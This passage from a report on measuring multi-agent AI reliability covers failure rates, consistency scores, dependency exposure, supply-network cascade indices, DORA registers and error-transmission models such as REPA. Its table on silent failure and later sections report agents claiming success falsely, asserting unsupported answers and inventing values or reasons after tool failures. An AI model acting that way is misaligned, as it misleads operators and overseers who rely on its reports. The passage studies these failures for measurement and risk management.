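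Consistency includes whether an agent gets the same outcome when it repeats a task. If *p* is its success rate on one task over several runs, its score for that task is (2*p* − 1)², and the overall score is the average across tasks. Suppose one agent always succeeds on half its tasks and always fails on the rest, while another succeeds half the time on every task. Both have a 50% success rate, but the first scores 1 and the second scores 0. A company could use the first agent only for the tasks it can do, but it would have to check all of the second agent's work.

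Robustness is measured by comparing success rates before and after a disturbance, such as a tool error or a reworded instruction. Predictability concerns the agent's stated confidence. If an agent is much less confident when it is wrong, a company can send its low-confidence outputs to a person and catch some failures that would otherwise be silent.

For safety, Rabanser and colleagues separate how often an agent breaks a rule from how bad the consequences are:

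safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation

Rabanser and colleagues give a low-severity violation a weight of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. An agent that commits a medium violation in 2% of tasks gets the same safety score, 0.99, as one that commits a high violation in 1%. Whether these count as equally bad depends entirely on the weights. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

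One study tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on GAIA and on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. Overall reliability improved only slightly over that period, and less than accuracy did. The most common violation on τ-bench was an incorrect charge or refund, which is a wrong action even if the rest of the conversation goes well.

The observer can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24, including incorrect answer keys. An agent that does the right thing counts as having failed if the answer key is wrong.

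### Failure rates and the mix of tasks

The same agents can fail at very different rates on different tasks. In the arrangement with the direct line, Zhou and colleagues found that altered messages led to failure in 99.6% of runs on online shopping tasks but only 3.1% on software repair. Missing content led to failure more often on software repair, in 100% of runs compared with 53.0% for shopping. The software tasks required explicit evidence for the final decision, so runs failed when a message left it out.

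Wording matters too. Gupta's agents completed 96.9% of runs with the original instructions and 88.1% when he reworded them and added distractions and corrections. So a failure rate describes an agent together with its tasks, instructions and tools. Engineers call the mix of demands that a system receives in use its operational profile. For a given profile,

failure rate = the sum over kinds of task of (share of tasks of that kind) × (failure rate on that kind)

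In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) applied this formula to agents that read the official hazard statements for chemicals from images of web pages. An answer counted as correct only if it listed exactly the statements in the European Chemicals Agency's record. They ran each of three models ten times on each of nine substances. The weakest, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, made no errors in 20 runs on substances with one hazard statement, but failed in 30 of 70 runs on substances with several. If 80% of requests concern substances with several statements, as Tunctürk and colleagues assumed, its overall failure rate would be 34%. If only 20% do, it would be 9%.

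Tunctürk and colleagues report each model's failure rate as an interval. Their estimates are Bayesian, meaning they combine test results with a prior, an assumption about reliability made before seeing the results. With few tests, the choice of prior can change the estimate considerably, so they used a range of priors, and each interval runs from the lowest estimate to the highest. The intervals were 0.05–3.6% for the best model (GPT-5-mini), 8.2–12.6% for the middle one (Gemini-2.5-Flash) and 33.9–37.7% for Qwen.

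They then calculated what would happen if the three models voted on each hazard statement. Their formula allows for a fault in the voting software itself:

system failure = P(voter fails) + (1 − P(voter fails)) × P(at least two models fail)

The interval was 3.6–6.2% with a voter that fails once in a thousand requests. Voting was much better than relying on the weakest model, but not clearly better than using the best one alone, because the two weaker models can outvote it. On substances with several statements, the best model never failed, while the other two failed in 10% and 43% of runs. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about 4% of the time. With a voter that fails 5% of the time, the interval rises to 8.3–10.8%, and voting loses most of its advantage over the middle model.

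In the actual runs, voting corrected 36 of the 37 failures by individual models. In the remaining case, a call to Gemini failed because of a server error. The other two models then had to agree, and one of them left out a hazard statement. The formula had not included this fallback rule.

These intervals are too narrow. They leave out sampling error and are calculated as if ten runs on one substance were ten independent tests, although all of Gemini's failures came from a single substance. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted each substance once, the intervals widened to 0.4–33.5% for the best model and 4.8–40.7% for voting. Nine substances are too few to tell which is more reliable.

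### Why a shared definition helps

One objection to all these rates is that any threshold for failure is arbitrary. If the extractor agent reads $10.00 as $10.01, that is a failure under a strict rule but not under a tolerant one. Zhou and colleagues counted one run as a failure, even though its final answer was right, because a message had lost three required pieces of evidence.

The definition of default is arbitrary in the same way. A borrower who is 91 days late is hardly different from one who is 89 days late, and national supervisors may extend the 90-day limit to as many as 180 days for retail and public-sector debts. The definition is useful because many banks apply it. They must record defaults under it and adjust outside data that use a different one. They can pool records with banks that have comparable rating systems, and they need at least five years of data from at least one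 source to estimate a default probability.

Research on agents has no common definition, even for silent failure:

| Source | What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani | The agent claims success, but the database shows otherwise | Failures by agents that state when they are done | 75.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Work continues after a fault without a rejection or stop, and the task fails | Failures with complete detection records | 20.7% |
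| Kaynar and colleagues | The agent asserts a wrong or unsupported answer | All runs with a planned fault | 17.3% |
| *Fabrication After Tool Failure* | The agent asserts a value it lacks, or invents a reason for withholding one | Cases of tool failure | 10–25% |

Some of these differences are easy to remove. The 17.3% from Kaynar and colleagues, for example, becomes 32% when counted only among runs that did not end in a correct answer. But the 32% still isn't comparable to the 20.7% from Zhou and colleagues, who checked whether anything stopped the work after the fault, not what the agent finally claimed.

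A common definition of failure could leave open how large an error is acceptable. If companies logged the size of each pricing error, they could recount failures later under a different threshold. The Basel standards similarly require banks to keep records detailed enough to reassign past borrowers to different credit grades.

Comparable records would still be harder to collect for agents than for borrowers. A lender notices a missed payment because it is waiting for the money, but an agent's wrong price can go unnoticed indefinitely unless someone checks a sample of outputs against the original documents. Records of agents also go out of date faster. The Basel standards require past data to be comparable to the bank's current loans. The equivalent for an agent would be records from a similar model with similar instructions, tools and tasks. Five years of such records would cover about twice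 the period in which all 15 of the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested came out.

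## Measuring exposure and the spread of halted work

Nothing records the size of a connection between two agents the way a loan contract records the sum lent, so the four-agent company has to choose a measure. Different measures can rank the same connections differently.

### Five ways to size a dependency

The table applies five candidate measures to the company's three connections. The figures are invented.

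| Measure | Data it needs | Extractor → pricing | Extractor → reporting | Pricing → ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls per day | Message logs | 500 | 1 | 40 |
| Share of the receiver's inputs | Logs showing the origin of each input | 20% | 100% | 50% |
| Value of the tasks that pass through, per day | Logs matched to sales and order records | $50,000 of sales | No direct value | $20,000 of orders |
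| Permissions the receiver holds | Access settings | Change any price | Write reports | Place orders of up to $100,000 |
| Time without input until a substitute is running | Outage drills and a record of stored data | 6 hours | 2 hours | 1 hour |

The number of calls is the easiest measure to collect and probably the least useful. The reporting agent receives only one file a day, but every figure in its report comes from that file. The company could cut the 500 calls to one by sending the prices in a batch, but the pricing agent would depend on the extractor as much as before.

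The share of inputs avoids this problem but doesn't account for whether the receiver can work without those inputs. The pricing agent gets 80% of its inputs from elsewhere, such as sales records and competitors' prices, but it can't set a sensible price without knowing what the product costs.

The value of the tasks is measured in money, as a loan is, but the company can lose more than that value, whereas a lender can't lose more than the amount it lent. An order for 1,000 units instead of 100 can cost more than the correct order was worth, while a delayed order may go through the next day at no cost. The company also can't add these values across connections, because the same $20,000 of orders depends on the extractor's work too and would be counted more than once.

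Permissions limit what a wrong action can do, and the company can look them up before anything goes wrong. They are of little use for measuring a halt, since a stopped agent isn't using its permissions. The time until a substitute is running matters most in a halt, and it varies between agents that receive the same input. Here the reporting agent has four hours of stored data and the pricing agent has none. After a silent failure, nobody looks for a substitute until someone finds the error, so the time to detection matters first.

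No single measure can therefore replace the sum lent. A model of halts needs data on which inputs an agent can't do without, how much of them still arrives, and how long the rest is missing. A model of wrong actions needs data on permissions and the value of the tasks.

### Counting the cascade twice

Nagaraj and Lee use blast radius to measure a single agent's exposure. An agent can reach things directly, with its own permissions, or indirectly, through other agents that act on its output. A network model gives wrong results if the blast radius includes both kinds of reach.

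Suppose the ordering agent's blast radius is $60,000, and the extractor can only write to the price table, so it can't spend anything itself. If an extractor error has a 10% chance of leading to a bad order that loses the whole $60,000, the expected loss from an extractor error is $6,000.

Suppose someone has recorded the extractor's blast radius as $60,000 because its prices feed into the orders. A model that adds each agent's own loss to the losses it causes elsewhere would start with $60,000 and add 10% of the ordering agent's $60,000. The total of $66,000 is more than all the money at stake. The model counts the orders twice, first as the extractor's own exposure, as if the error were certain to reach them, and again as a loss that spreads through the network.

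Leytes (2026), in *Cyber-Financial Contagion*, uses "blast radius" in the indirect sense and says that an AI vendor's blast radius depends on the banks it serves. A network model should calculate blast radius in this sense, because using it as an input would assume part of the answer.

The exposure matrix for banks avoids the problem because it lists only direct loans. In the three-bank example, bank A lost 16 after bank C failed, but the matrix has no entry for a loan from A to C. The equivalent rule for agents is to count only what each agent can reach with its own permissions. A figure that includes indirect reach may still help a company decide which agent to guard most closely, as long as nobody adds together the figures for different agents.

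### How one halt reduces output elsewhere

Economists who study supply chains measure how halts spread with a method that doesn't require loans or equity. They suppose that one firm stops, then calculate how much every other firm can still produce. *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (Diem, Borsos and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to Hungary.

Each firm has a remaining output *h*, which is 1 in normal operation and 0 if the firm has stopped. (This *h* is not the per-step hazard of an agent.) How far *h* falls depends on which inputs the firm has lost. An input is essential if the firm can't produce without it in the short term, as with rubber for a tyre maker. Output can't exceed the level the scarcest essential input allows. Losing non-essential inputs, such as consulting, reduces output in proportion, down to the level the firm could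 manage with none of them.

Suppose a tyre maker could run at 80% of normal output with no non-essential inputs, and at 90% with half of them. If only 30% of its rubber arrives, it can run at 30%. If both shortages happen at once, the lower limit applies, and *h* is 0.3. Rubber from different suppliers counts as one input, so a tyre maker that buys equally from two suppliers and loses one still has half its rubber. Diem and colleagues also assume that suppliers with a small share of their market are easier to replace.

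A firm that stops producing also stops buying, which reduces its suppliers' sales. Diem and colleagues calculate this effect separately and, for each firm, keep the lower of the two values of *h*. They repeat the calculation through the network until the values settle. The Economic Systemic Risk Index (ESRI) of the firm that stopped is then

ESRI of firm *i* = the sum over all firms *j* of (firm *j*'s share of total sales) × (1 − *h* of firm *j*)

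The index estimates the share of the network's output that would be lost if a firm failed and nobody replaced its supply or demand. If a firm with 10% of all sales stops, and this halves the output of a customer with 30% of all sales, the index is 10% + 30% × 0.5, or 25%.

### Hungary's 32 riskiest firms

Diem and colleagues used value added tax records to reconstruct the sales between 91,595 Hungarian firms in 2017. They found 32 firms with an index near 23%, so the failure of any one of them would affect almost a quarter of national output. The index was below 1% for 99.8% of firms.

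The 32 firms had nearly the same index, although the largest was roughly 10,000 times the size of the smallest. About two-thirds of them belonged to a core of firms that depended on one another for essential inputs, directly or through others. If one stopped, they all stopped, so each had the same effect on the economy. The rest supplied this core. Some were small and would have had a low index if they had supplied other customers instead.

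Adding these indices together would also count the same loss repeatedly. Thirty-two firms at 23% each come to more than 700% of national output. Diem and colleagues report that the 32 firms contribute 45% of the entire systemic risk, but this is their share of the sum of all the indices, not the share of output that would be lost if they all failed.

The 23% also depends heavily on which inputs are essential. Diem and colleagues had no firm-level data on this, so they inferred it from each firm's industry. For manufacturers and other physical producers, they treated everything bought from other physical producers as essential. When they treated every input as essential for all firms, 66 firms had an index of about 42%. The values were much lower when they treated none as essential, and the group of equally risky firms disappeared. The network was also unstable, as only 20 of the 32 riskiest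 firms in 2016 were still in the group a year later.

Recording every connection is a lot of work, but totals can hide how a shock will spread. Diem and colleagues compared three shocks of the same total size to the 69 firms that make electronic components. The first cut the output of all 69 by 18%, and the other two each hit a different single firm. The three shocks would look identical in industry-level data, but they affected other industries very differently because firms in the same industry have different suppliers and customers. Among the firms with recorded inputs, 56% of pairs had no supplying industry in common.

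Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Reconstructing Large-Scale Production Networks*, reached a similar conclusion for six economies, including a US network of about 6.5 million firms and 340 million links. None of a firm's size, number of connections or industry was a good guide to the losses its failure would cause. Keeping only the major connections overstated the largest risks by a factor of ten or more. Links worth less than 1% of a buyer's spending accounted for 88–99% of the firms a shock could reach in two steps.

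Bhattathiripad and Veetil did not observe these networks but generated them from public data on industries and firm sizes, spreading each firm's purchases as evenly as the data allowed. This assumption is probably partly why small links matter so much. Their method also shows that researchers can use aggregated data to generate a plausible full network, as Bardoscia and colleagues did for banks. But researchers can't tell from the totals alone which particular firm or agent is the dangerous one.

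### Six hours without the extractor

The same method works for the four-agent company. The extractor's output is essential to the pricing and reporting agents, and prices are essential to the ordering agent. The effect on suppliers is mostly absent, because the extractor loses nothing if no other agent collects its output.

Time has to be added. Diem and colleagues acknowledge that the steps in their calculation don't correspond to any particular number of days or weeks. For agents, a company can multiply lost output by hours:

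lost agent-hours = the sum over agents of (hours) × (1 − *h*)

Suppose the extractor halts for six hours. The pricing agent has no stored data, so it also stops for six hours, as does the ordering agent. The reporting agent has four hours of stored data, so it stops for only the last two. The loss is 6 + 6 + 6 + 2 = 20 agent-hours.

Now suppose a substitute takes over immediately at half the extractor's capacity. The extractor is still out for six hours. The pricing and ordering agents run at half speed (*h* = 0.5) and lose three hours each. The reporting agent needs six hours' worth of data and gets three from the substitute and four from storage, so it loses nothing. The total falls to 6 + 3 + 3 + 0 = 12 hours.

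If the substitute takes two hours to start, the pricing and ordering agents lose four hours each, and the total is 14 hours. The reporting agent still loses nothing, because its stored data covers the gap exactly. So the calculation uses three things the company could measure: how long a switch takes, how much the substitute can do, and how much data each agent has stored.

Agent-hours give a common unit, but they still need weights, because without them an hour of reporting counts the same as an hour of ordering. Diem and colleagues weight firms by sales. *ESRIcascade.jl* (Devetak and Klimek, 2026), a software package for calculating the index, lets users replace sales with other weights, such as the number of workers. Agents have no sales, and their running costs may have little to do with how important their work is.

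The choice of weights can change how useful the substitute looks. With equal weights, the substitute cuts the loss by 40%, from 20 to 12. One could argue that the extractor should have a weight of zero, because its work only matters through the agents that use it. With that weight, the substitute cuts the loss by 57%, from 14 to 6.

Two other assumptions fit factories better than agents. The method treats lost hours as lost work, but the pricing agent might clear a six-hour backlog in minutes once the data returns. It also assumes that an agent without an essential input stops, as a tyre factory would without rubber. An agent can instead make up a number, as some did when Kaynar and colleagues denied them access to a file. A halt at the extractor could therefore cause a silent failure at the pricing agent, and the count of agent-hours would include that time as normal work.

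### When agents share a provider

Suppose instead that all four agents run on the same AI model, and its provider has a six-hour outage. The agents all stop at once, and the loss is 24 agent-hours. The reporting agent's stored data doesn't help, because the agent can't run. A substitute extractor on the same model would stop as well.

This is a common exposure, meaning that many agents depend on the same model, provider or input, so one fault reaches them all at once. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the European Systemic Risk Board, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) list common exposure and interconnectedness as separate sources of systemic risk in finance. The two can overlap, as when many institutions have contracts with one large central institution, but institutions can also share a risk without dealing with one another. Cecchetti and colleagues warn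 that a flaw in a model many institutions use could make them fail simultaneously, and that interbank exposure matrices don't capture this risk well.

A company can record common exposure in a second table, with a row for each agent and a column for each model, provider or data source. Recording it in the table of connections between agents would cause errors. If the company treated the outage as a fault that starts at the extractor and spreads, it would wrongly conclude that the stored data protects the reporting agent. If it linked every pair of agents that share a model, it would wrongly conclude that a crash caused by one badly formatted document stops all four.

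The second table is hard to fill in because a company knows which providers it pays, but may not know which model each tool runs on. Two tools from different vendors may run on the same model, so replacing one with the other may not protect the company from an outage.

### A compromised vendor and 220 banks

Leytes's model includes both kinds of exposure. Its four layers are AI vendors, banks, the loans between banks, and the banks' customer accounts. A compromise starts at one vendor, and at each step it can spread to other vendors and impair the banks they serve. A bank's impairment runs from 0 to 1 and rises by 0.10 to 0.35 each time a compromised vendor affects the bank. Banks impaired beyond a threshold pass losses to other banks in proportion to the loans between them. A bank defaults when these losses exceed a set fraction of its capital. The fraction is lower when the model includes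 a fall in prices from forced asset sales.

Leytes ran the model on synthetic data with 60 vendors, 220 banks, 2,476 connections between vendors and banks, and 1,400 between banks. On average, a compromise that started at one of the most critical vendors impaired 128 banks at the peak and caused 8.1 defaults and $1,612 billion in losses. One that started at a vendor of medium criticality impaired 71 banks and caused 1.4 defaults and $194 billion in losses. Compromising ten randomly chosen vendors of low criticality together impaired about 27 banks and caused almost no losses. When vendors took twice as long to install a fix, the average loss from a compromise at one of the most critical vendors rose to $2,342 billion.

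Leytes concludes that market concentration matters more than the number of compromised vendors. In this model, this result follows largely from how Leytes generated the data. The most critical vendors were more likely to be connected to banks, and the largest vendor served 194 of the 220 banks, compared with a median of 32. Leytes notes that the data don't represent any particular country or vendor, and that none of the results is a forecast for a real institution.

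Some of the assumptions are also hard to defend. One is that a compromised vendor has a 10% chance per step of infecting any other vendor that shares a client bank with it. Sharing a client doesn't necessarily give an attacker a way from one vendor's systems into another's. The average vendor shares a bank with about 41 of the other 59, which helps explain why 43 vendors were compromised at the peak in the worst cases.

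The model also treats an outage, a tampered AI model and a data theft as the same kind of impairment. A bank would notice an outage immediately, but a tampered AI model could approve bad loans for weeks before anyone noticed. Leytes recognises this delay when describing the problem, but the model has no separate path for it.

Even the size of a connection is unclear. Leytes defines it as the share of a bank's AI-driven operations that pass through the vendor. The formula for the probability of impairment then divides this share by the bank's total assets, which would make sense only if the size were a sum of money. Taken literally, the formula implies that if two banks depend equally on the vendor, and one has a hundred times the assets of the other, the larger bank is a hundred times less likely to be impaired at each step.

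### What the EU's contract registers record

Real data on dependence between companies exists. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial companies to keep a register of their contracts with suppliers of information and communication technology (ICT). The official templates on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, include several fields that resemble the measures of exposure. Under the same regulation, companies also report how much they rely on each service that supports a critical or important function.

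| Field | Form of the answer | What it could help measure |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cost of a provider | Sum of money | Size of the contract |
| Reliance on the service | Four levels, from "not significant" to "full reliance" | Whether the input is essential |
| Recovery time objective | Hours | Length of a halt |
| Substitutability of the provider | Four levels, from "not substitutable" to "easily substitutable" | Difficulty of switching |
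| Alternative provider identified | Yes, no or not assessed | Availability of a substitute |
| Impact of discontinuing the service | Low, medium, high or not assessed | Severity of a halt |
| Rank in the supply chain | 1 for a direct provider, 2 for its subcontractor, and so on | Common exposure |

Only the cost is in money, and it is what the company pays for the service, not what it would lose without it, so an essential service can look minor if it is cheap. The recovery time objective is in hours, the unit the agent-hour calculation needs, but it is a target, not a measured time. Companies also enter 0 if they have no target, so a model that used the entries uncorrected would treat these functions as recovering instantly.

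The other fields use categories, which a modeler would have to turn into numbers. Reliance is the easiest to convert, because the regulation describes each level. Material reliance, for example, means that a disruption lasting more than a few minutes or hours would have a significant but manageable effect. For impact and substitutability, companies define the levels themselves, so one bank's "medium" may be another's "high".

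The registers are more useful for common exposure. Supervisors can compare them to see which companies depend on the same provider, and use them to decide which providers are critical to the whole financial sector. They designated 19 critical providers in 2025, according to Finance Magnates' *EU Regulators Advance Third-Party ICT Oversight Under DORA and Reiterate Crypto Warnings*. The ranks can also reveal when different direct providers rely on the same subcontractor. But companies generally have to list subcontractors only for services that support a critical or important function, and only if a disruption at the subcontractor would impair the service, so a model provider behind a minor software tool might not appear.

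Supervisors also have reports of major ICT incidents. Almost one-third of those reported in 2025 originated with third parties, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT related incidents* (2026), and two-thirds of all major incidents caused little or no disruption to clients and transactions. The law firm Pillsbury reports that supervisors intend to analyse the registers together with the incident reports, which could show whether the services that companies rate as essential do the most damage when they fail. Outside researchers can't do this with the published report because the ESAs (2026), the EU's three financial supervisory authorities, give only anonymised and aggregated information in it.

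The registers list contracts between companies, so they wouldn't include the three connections in the four-agent company. The company would have to build its own register from its logs. It could reuse some of the fields but would need to add at least one. The reliance levels describe what happens if a service is disrupted, and the impact field covers what happens if it is discontinued. Both concern halts, so neither would help to estimate the effect of a supplier, or an extractor agent, that keeps running but delivers the wrong figure.

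## How much of an error passes from one agent to the next

If the extractor agent misreads a price and keeps running, the damage depends on what the pricing agent does with the wrong figure. It may use the figure, detect that it is unusual, or rely on other information. The transmission coefficient, which researchers estimate by experiment, measures how much of an error in an agent's input appears in its output.

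### Running the same task twice

The basic method is to run a task once with correct input and once with a deliberate error, keep everything else the same, and compare the outputs. Suppose the company does this with 100 products. The pricing agent sets a harmful price for 5 of them when the costs are correct and for 65 when the costs are misread, so the error raises the rate of harmful prices by 60 percentage points. The runs with correct costs show how many harmful prices the agent would have set anyway.

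In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) compared 1,085 pairs of runs, each with one clean run and one containing an error, across seven models that used simulated tools such as a weather service and a calendar. To introduce the error, Gurram replaced a value in the agent's first tool call with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester instead of London. The final answer was wrong in 52.4% of clean runs and 74.5% of runs with the error, an increase of 22.0 points.

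Two of the seven models showed no effect because of how they used tools, not because they resisted the error. One rarely ran any tools, and most of the other's calls were invalid and never ran. In pairs where all of the altered run's calls worked, the increase was 44.7 points.

The same method can follow a change through several agents. Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, asked chains of three agents whether each of 32 Taiwanese officials should be recalled from office. They showed the first agent ten real social media comments, most of them in favour of recall. On a scale from −1 to 1, the comments moved its judgement by 0.171 towards recall. The second agent saw the official evidence and the first agent's judgement and reasons, but not the comments, and its judgement moved by 0.105. The third agent's moved by 0.078. The first handoff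 passed on 61% of the shift and the second passed on 74%. Whether to recall an official has no agreed right answer, so these figures measure how much influence passes between agents, not how much error.

### Splitting transmission into two parts

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure how much of an error each agent passes on and use the results to predict what reaches the final output. They call their model REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents).

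The measurement starts with paired runs, one clean and one altered. An AI judge compares each agent's input and output across the two runs and scores the difference from 0 to 1 in four error channels: factual errors, hallucination, faithfulness to sources, and irrelevance to the task. The clean run doesn't have to be correct, because the scores measure only how far the two runs differ.

REPA then describes each agent with two tables of coefficients:

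error in an agent's input = *A* × (injected error and errors in the messages it receives)

error in its output = *M* × (error in its input)

The input-assembly map *A* covers what reaches the agent. For example, a wrong cost may make up most of a short message or very little of a long one. The agent-response map *M* covers what the agent does with that input. A company would fix a problem in *A* by changing the messages and a problem in *M* by changing the agent.

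*M* has a row for each output channel and a column for each input channel, so it can represent one kind of error causing another. Suppose an agent passes on 60% of a factual error and also produces hallucinated content equal to 30% of it, perhaps by inventing an explanation for a wrong figure. A factual error of 0.4 in its input then produces 0.24 in the factual channel and 0.12 in the hallucination channel.

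Yu and colleagues estimate both maps by linear regression, with no coefficient allowed below zero. They then work through the agents in order, using the predicted output of each agent as the input to the next. With a single channel and invented coefficients, the calculation for the four-agent company looks like this:

| Step | Coefficient | Error after this step |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the extractor's input | – | 0.80 |
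| Extractor's response | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Assembly of the pricing agent's input | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Pricing agent's response | 1.5 | 0.30 |
| Assembly of the ordering agent's input | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Ordering agent's response | 0.5 | 0.15 |

The coefficients along a path multiply, and here their product is 0.1875. If several paths lead to the same agent, their contributions add up. For example, if the ordering agent also read the extractor's table, with an assembly coefficient of 0.25, its input error would rise from 0.30 to 0.40 and its output error from 0.15 to 0.20. The extractor's error can reach both agents in full, unlike a conserved loss, which would be divided between them.

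Loops need no special treatment if the number of rounds is fixed. An agent that runs three times counts as three agents in a row, so every path has an end.

REPA's main simplification is that each coefficient is constant, so doubling an error doubles its effect. A real pricing agent might accept a cost of $11 for a $10 item but reject $1,000. REPA can't represent this, because with constant coefficients a larger error in one agent never produces a smaller error in the next.

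In the recall experiment, the coefficient also varied, but in the opposite direction, with large shifts passing through more completely than small ones. When an agent received a judgement one step away from its own reading of the evidence on a seven-point scale, it moved back toward its own reading by about 38% of the gap on average. When the gap was three steps or more, it moved back by at most 22%.

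### Errors that reach one agent or all of them

Yu and colleagues tested three Qwen models, with 9, 14 and 122 billion parameters, in six workflows: a sequence, parallel voting, debate, a hierarchy, a feedback loop with a fixed number of rounds, and a mesh. Their main experiments used HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The ten settings in their benchmark are HotpotQA, two similar question sets, and seven subject areas, from the Roman Empire to machine learning.

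Each injected error reached either every agent that reads the shared task input (common exposure) or only one agent (localized exposure). Averaged over the six workflows, a common factual error cut accuracy by 16–27 percentage points, depending on the model, while a localized one cut it by about 2–4 points.

The loss also depended on how the agents were arranged. With the 14-billion-parameter model, a common error reduced accuracy from 38% to 8% in the mesh but only from 34% to 28% in the feedback loop. Without errors, the largest model was the most accurate in every workflow, but errors still reduced its accuracy by 21–33 percentage points.

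The gap between common and localized errors is a good reason to record common exposure separately from the connections between agents. But the 2–4 point figure probably doesn't apply to the company's extractor. Under localized exposure, other agents that read the shared input still had the correct version and could answer from it. The ordering agent never sees the supplier's document, so it has nothing to check the price against.

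The gap also isn't always this wide. When Hsu and colleagues showed the comments to all three agents instead of only the first, the shift in the later agents grew by only 0.032. The later agents had extensive official evidence in both cases.

### Good rankings, poor estimates of size

Yu and colleagues tested REPA by predicting the error in the final output for questions they had not used to fit the maps. They compared it with three simpler methods that predict this error directly from the injected error and ignore the agents in between. The ranges cover the three models.

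| Method | Rank correlation with measured response | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| One coefficient for everything | 0.04–0.27 | 0.27–0.29 |
| One coefficient per error channel | 0.09–0.44 | 0.26–0.28 |
| A full table from input channels to output channels | 0.36–0.58 | 0.25–0.26 |
| REPA | 0.83–0.85 | 0.22–0.24 |

REPA comes much closer than the alternatives to a rank correlation of 1, which would mean putting all the test conditions in the right order, from least to most affected. But its estimates of the size of the effect are barely better than theirs. On a scale from 0 to 1, an average error of 0.22–0.24 means that a condition with a predicted score of 0.3 could easily show hardly any effect or have an actual score above 0.5.

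Part of REPA's advantage in ranking may come from information that the simpler methods didn't have. REPA has separate coefficients for common and localized errors, while each simpler method uses the same coefficients for both. Since common errors do far more damage, distinguishing the two kinds would improve a method's ranking even if the method used no information about the agents in between. A fairer test would fit the simpler methods separately for each kind of exposure.

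Across the ten settings, the rank correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, while the mean absolute error ranged from 0.02 to 0.49. REPA had a correlation of 0.93 and an error of 0.02 on questions about DNA. On questions about photosynthesis, the correlation was still 0.82, but the error was 0.39.

A ranking is enough for some decisions, such as which agent to repair first. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues disabled some agents in each workflow and allowed one repair. To choose which agent to repair, they used a related calculation that subtracts the decline an agent inherits from earlier agents. The repair raised accuracy from 17% to about 31%, close to the intact system's 32%.

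These scores can't be used directly in a loss calculation because they are in the wrong unit. A score of 0.3 means that the judge found a difference of 0.3 between two texts, not that the final answer is wrong 30% of the time. To estimate an expected loss, the company would also have to measure how often a difference of that size leads to a bad order.

### Can an AI judge measure the error?

All of REPA's coefficients depend on the judge, DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Yu and colleagues compared its scores on 200 pairs of HotpotQA runs with the average scores of two other AI models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. They used the concordance coefficient, which is 1 only if two sets of scores are identical. A judge that always reported half the true change would have a perfect ordinary correlation but a lower concordance. DeepSeek's concordance with the average scores was 0.87 for factual errors and 0.60 for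 hallucination. Agreement between the two reference models was 0.93 and 0.75, respectively.

The judge is fairly reliable on factual errors but much less so on hallucination, because scores for faithfulness to sources varied more with the prompt and the model. Yu and colleagues treat the hallucination and task irrelevance channels as secondary. No humans scored the texts in this audit, so it can't detect mistakes that all the models share.

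A bigger problem is that the rankings in the table come from an earlier scoring method, in which the judge was given information about which error had been injected and told not to use it as evidence. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this was "not fully label-blind" and that the later audit does not validate those earlier measurements. If the label influenced the judge's scores more than the text did, inputs and outputs would appear more closely related than they were. The correlations of 0.83–0.85 therefore need to be measured again with the audited method.

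The choice of measurement method can hide most of an effect. On the same 1,085 pairs, a rule-based check showed an increase of 22.0 points, but Gurram found an increase of only 2.5 points when three AI models voted on each answer. The models compared answers with reference texts that only described the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", so they often couldn't tell whether a temperature was right. The rule-based check recomputed the correct tool results and compared the agent's values with them. Human reviewers who used the same reference texts as the models disagreed with this check on 18 runs. The recomputed results supported the check in 16 of these runs and the reviewers in none.

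REPA's judge avoids this problem because it compares two versions of a text, but it could still miss influence that leaves no visible trace. Only 4.9% of the reasons given by agents that had read the recall comments repeated a claim from them. Agents whose reasons repeated no claim also shifted their judgements, by 0.147 on average.

For agents with a memory, *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) measures an injected error in four places: the stored memory, ordinary responses, answers to questions designed to draw the error out, and the model's preferences between possible outputs. The error may appear in only some of these places, so a single pair of runs can give several coefficients.

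### A right response to a wrong number

Exact rules can also mislead. Suppose the extractor reports a cost of $100 instead of $10, and the pricing agent adds its usual 30%. The price comes out at $130 when it should be $13. A rule that accepts only $13 counts the whole error as passed on, even though the pricing agent did its own job correctly.

Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, found that this kind of scoring can determine the result in advance. They gave models chains of tool calls in which each call depended on the one before. They compared each model's accuracy when all earlier steps had been corrected with its accuracy when it continued from its own work. On chains of six calls, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 57.2% with corrected steps and 17.9% without, a relative loss of 69%. Another small model lost 68%. Three stronger models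 lost little or nothing on most chains, largely because they made few mistakes to carry forward.

Four of the five models made mistakes before the last step of a chain, and none of the 869 steps that followed a mistake in the same chain counted as correct. This was almost inevitable, because each correct value depended on hidden constants in the tools, and a model that had already made a mistake had no way to work it out. A model that tried to correct itself 20% of the time would have had no correct steps after a mistake, the same result as a model that never tried.

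Noorain and colleagues then rescored the same outputs and asked whether each step was correct given the value the model actually had. By this measure, an earlier mistake reduced the two small models' accuracy by only 15% and 32%, though with wide margins of error.

The exact-match score is more useful to the company for estimating damage, because customers see the price of $130. The company could use the conditional score to judge whether improving the pricing agent's arithmetic would help. In this example it wouldn't, but a check for implausible costs might.

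### Do later agents correct earlier mistakes?

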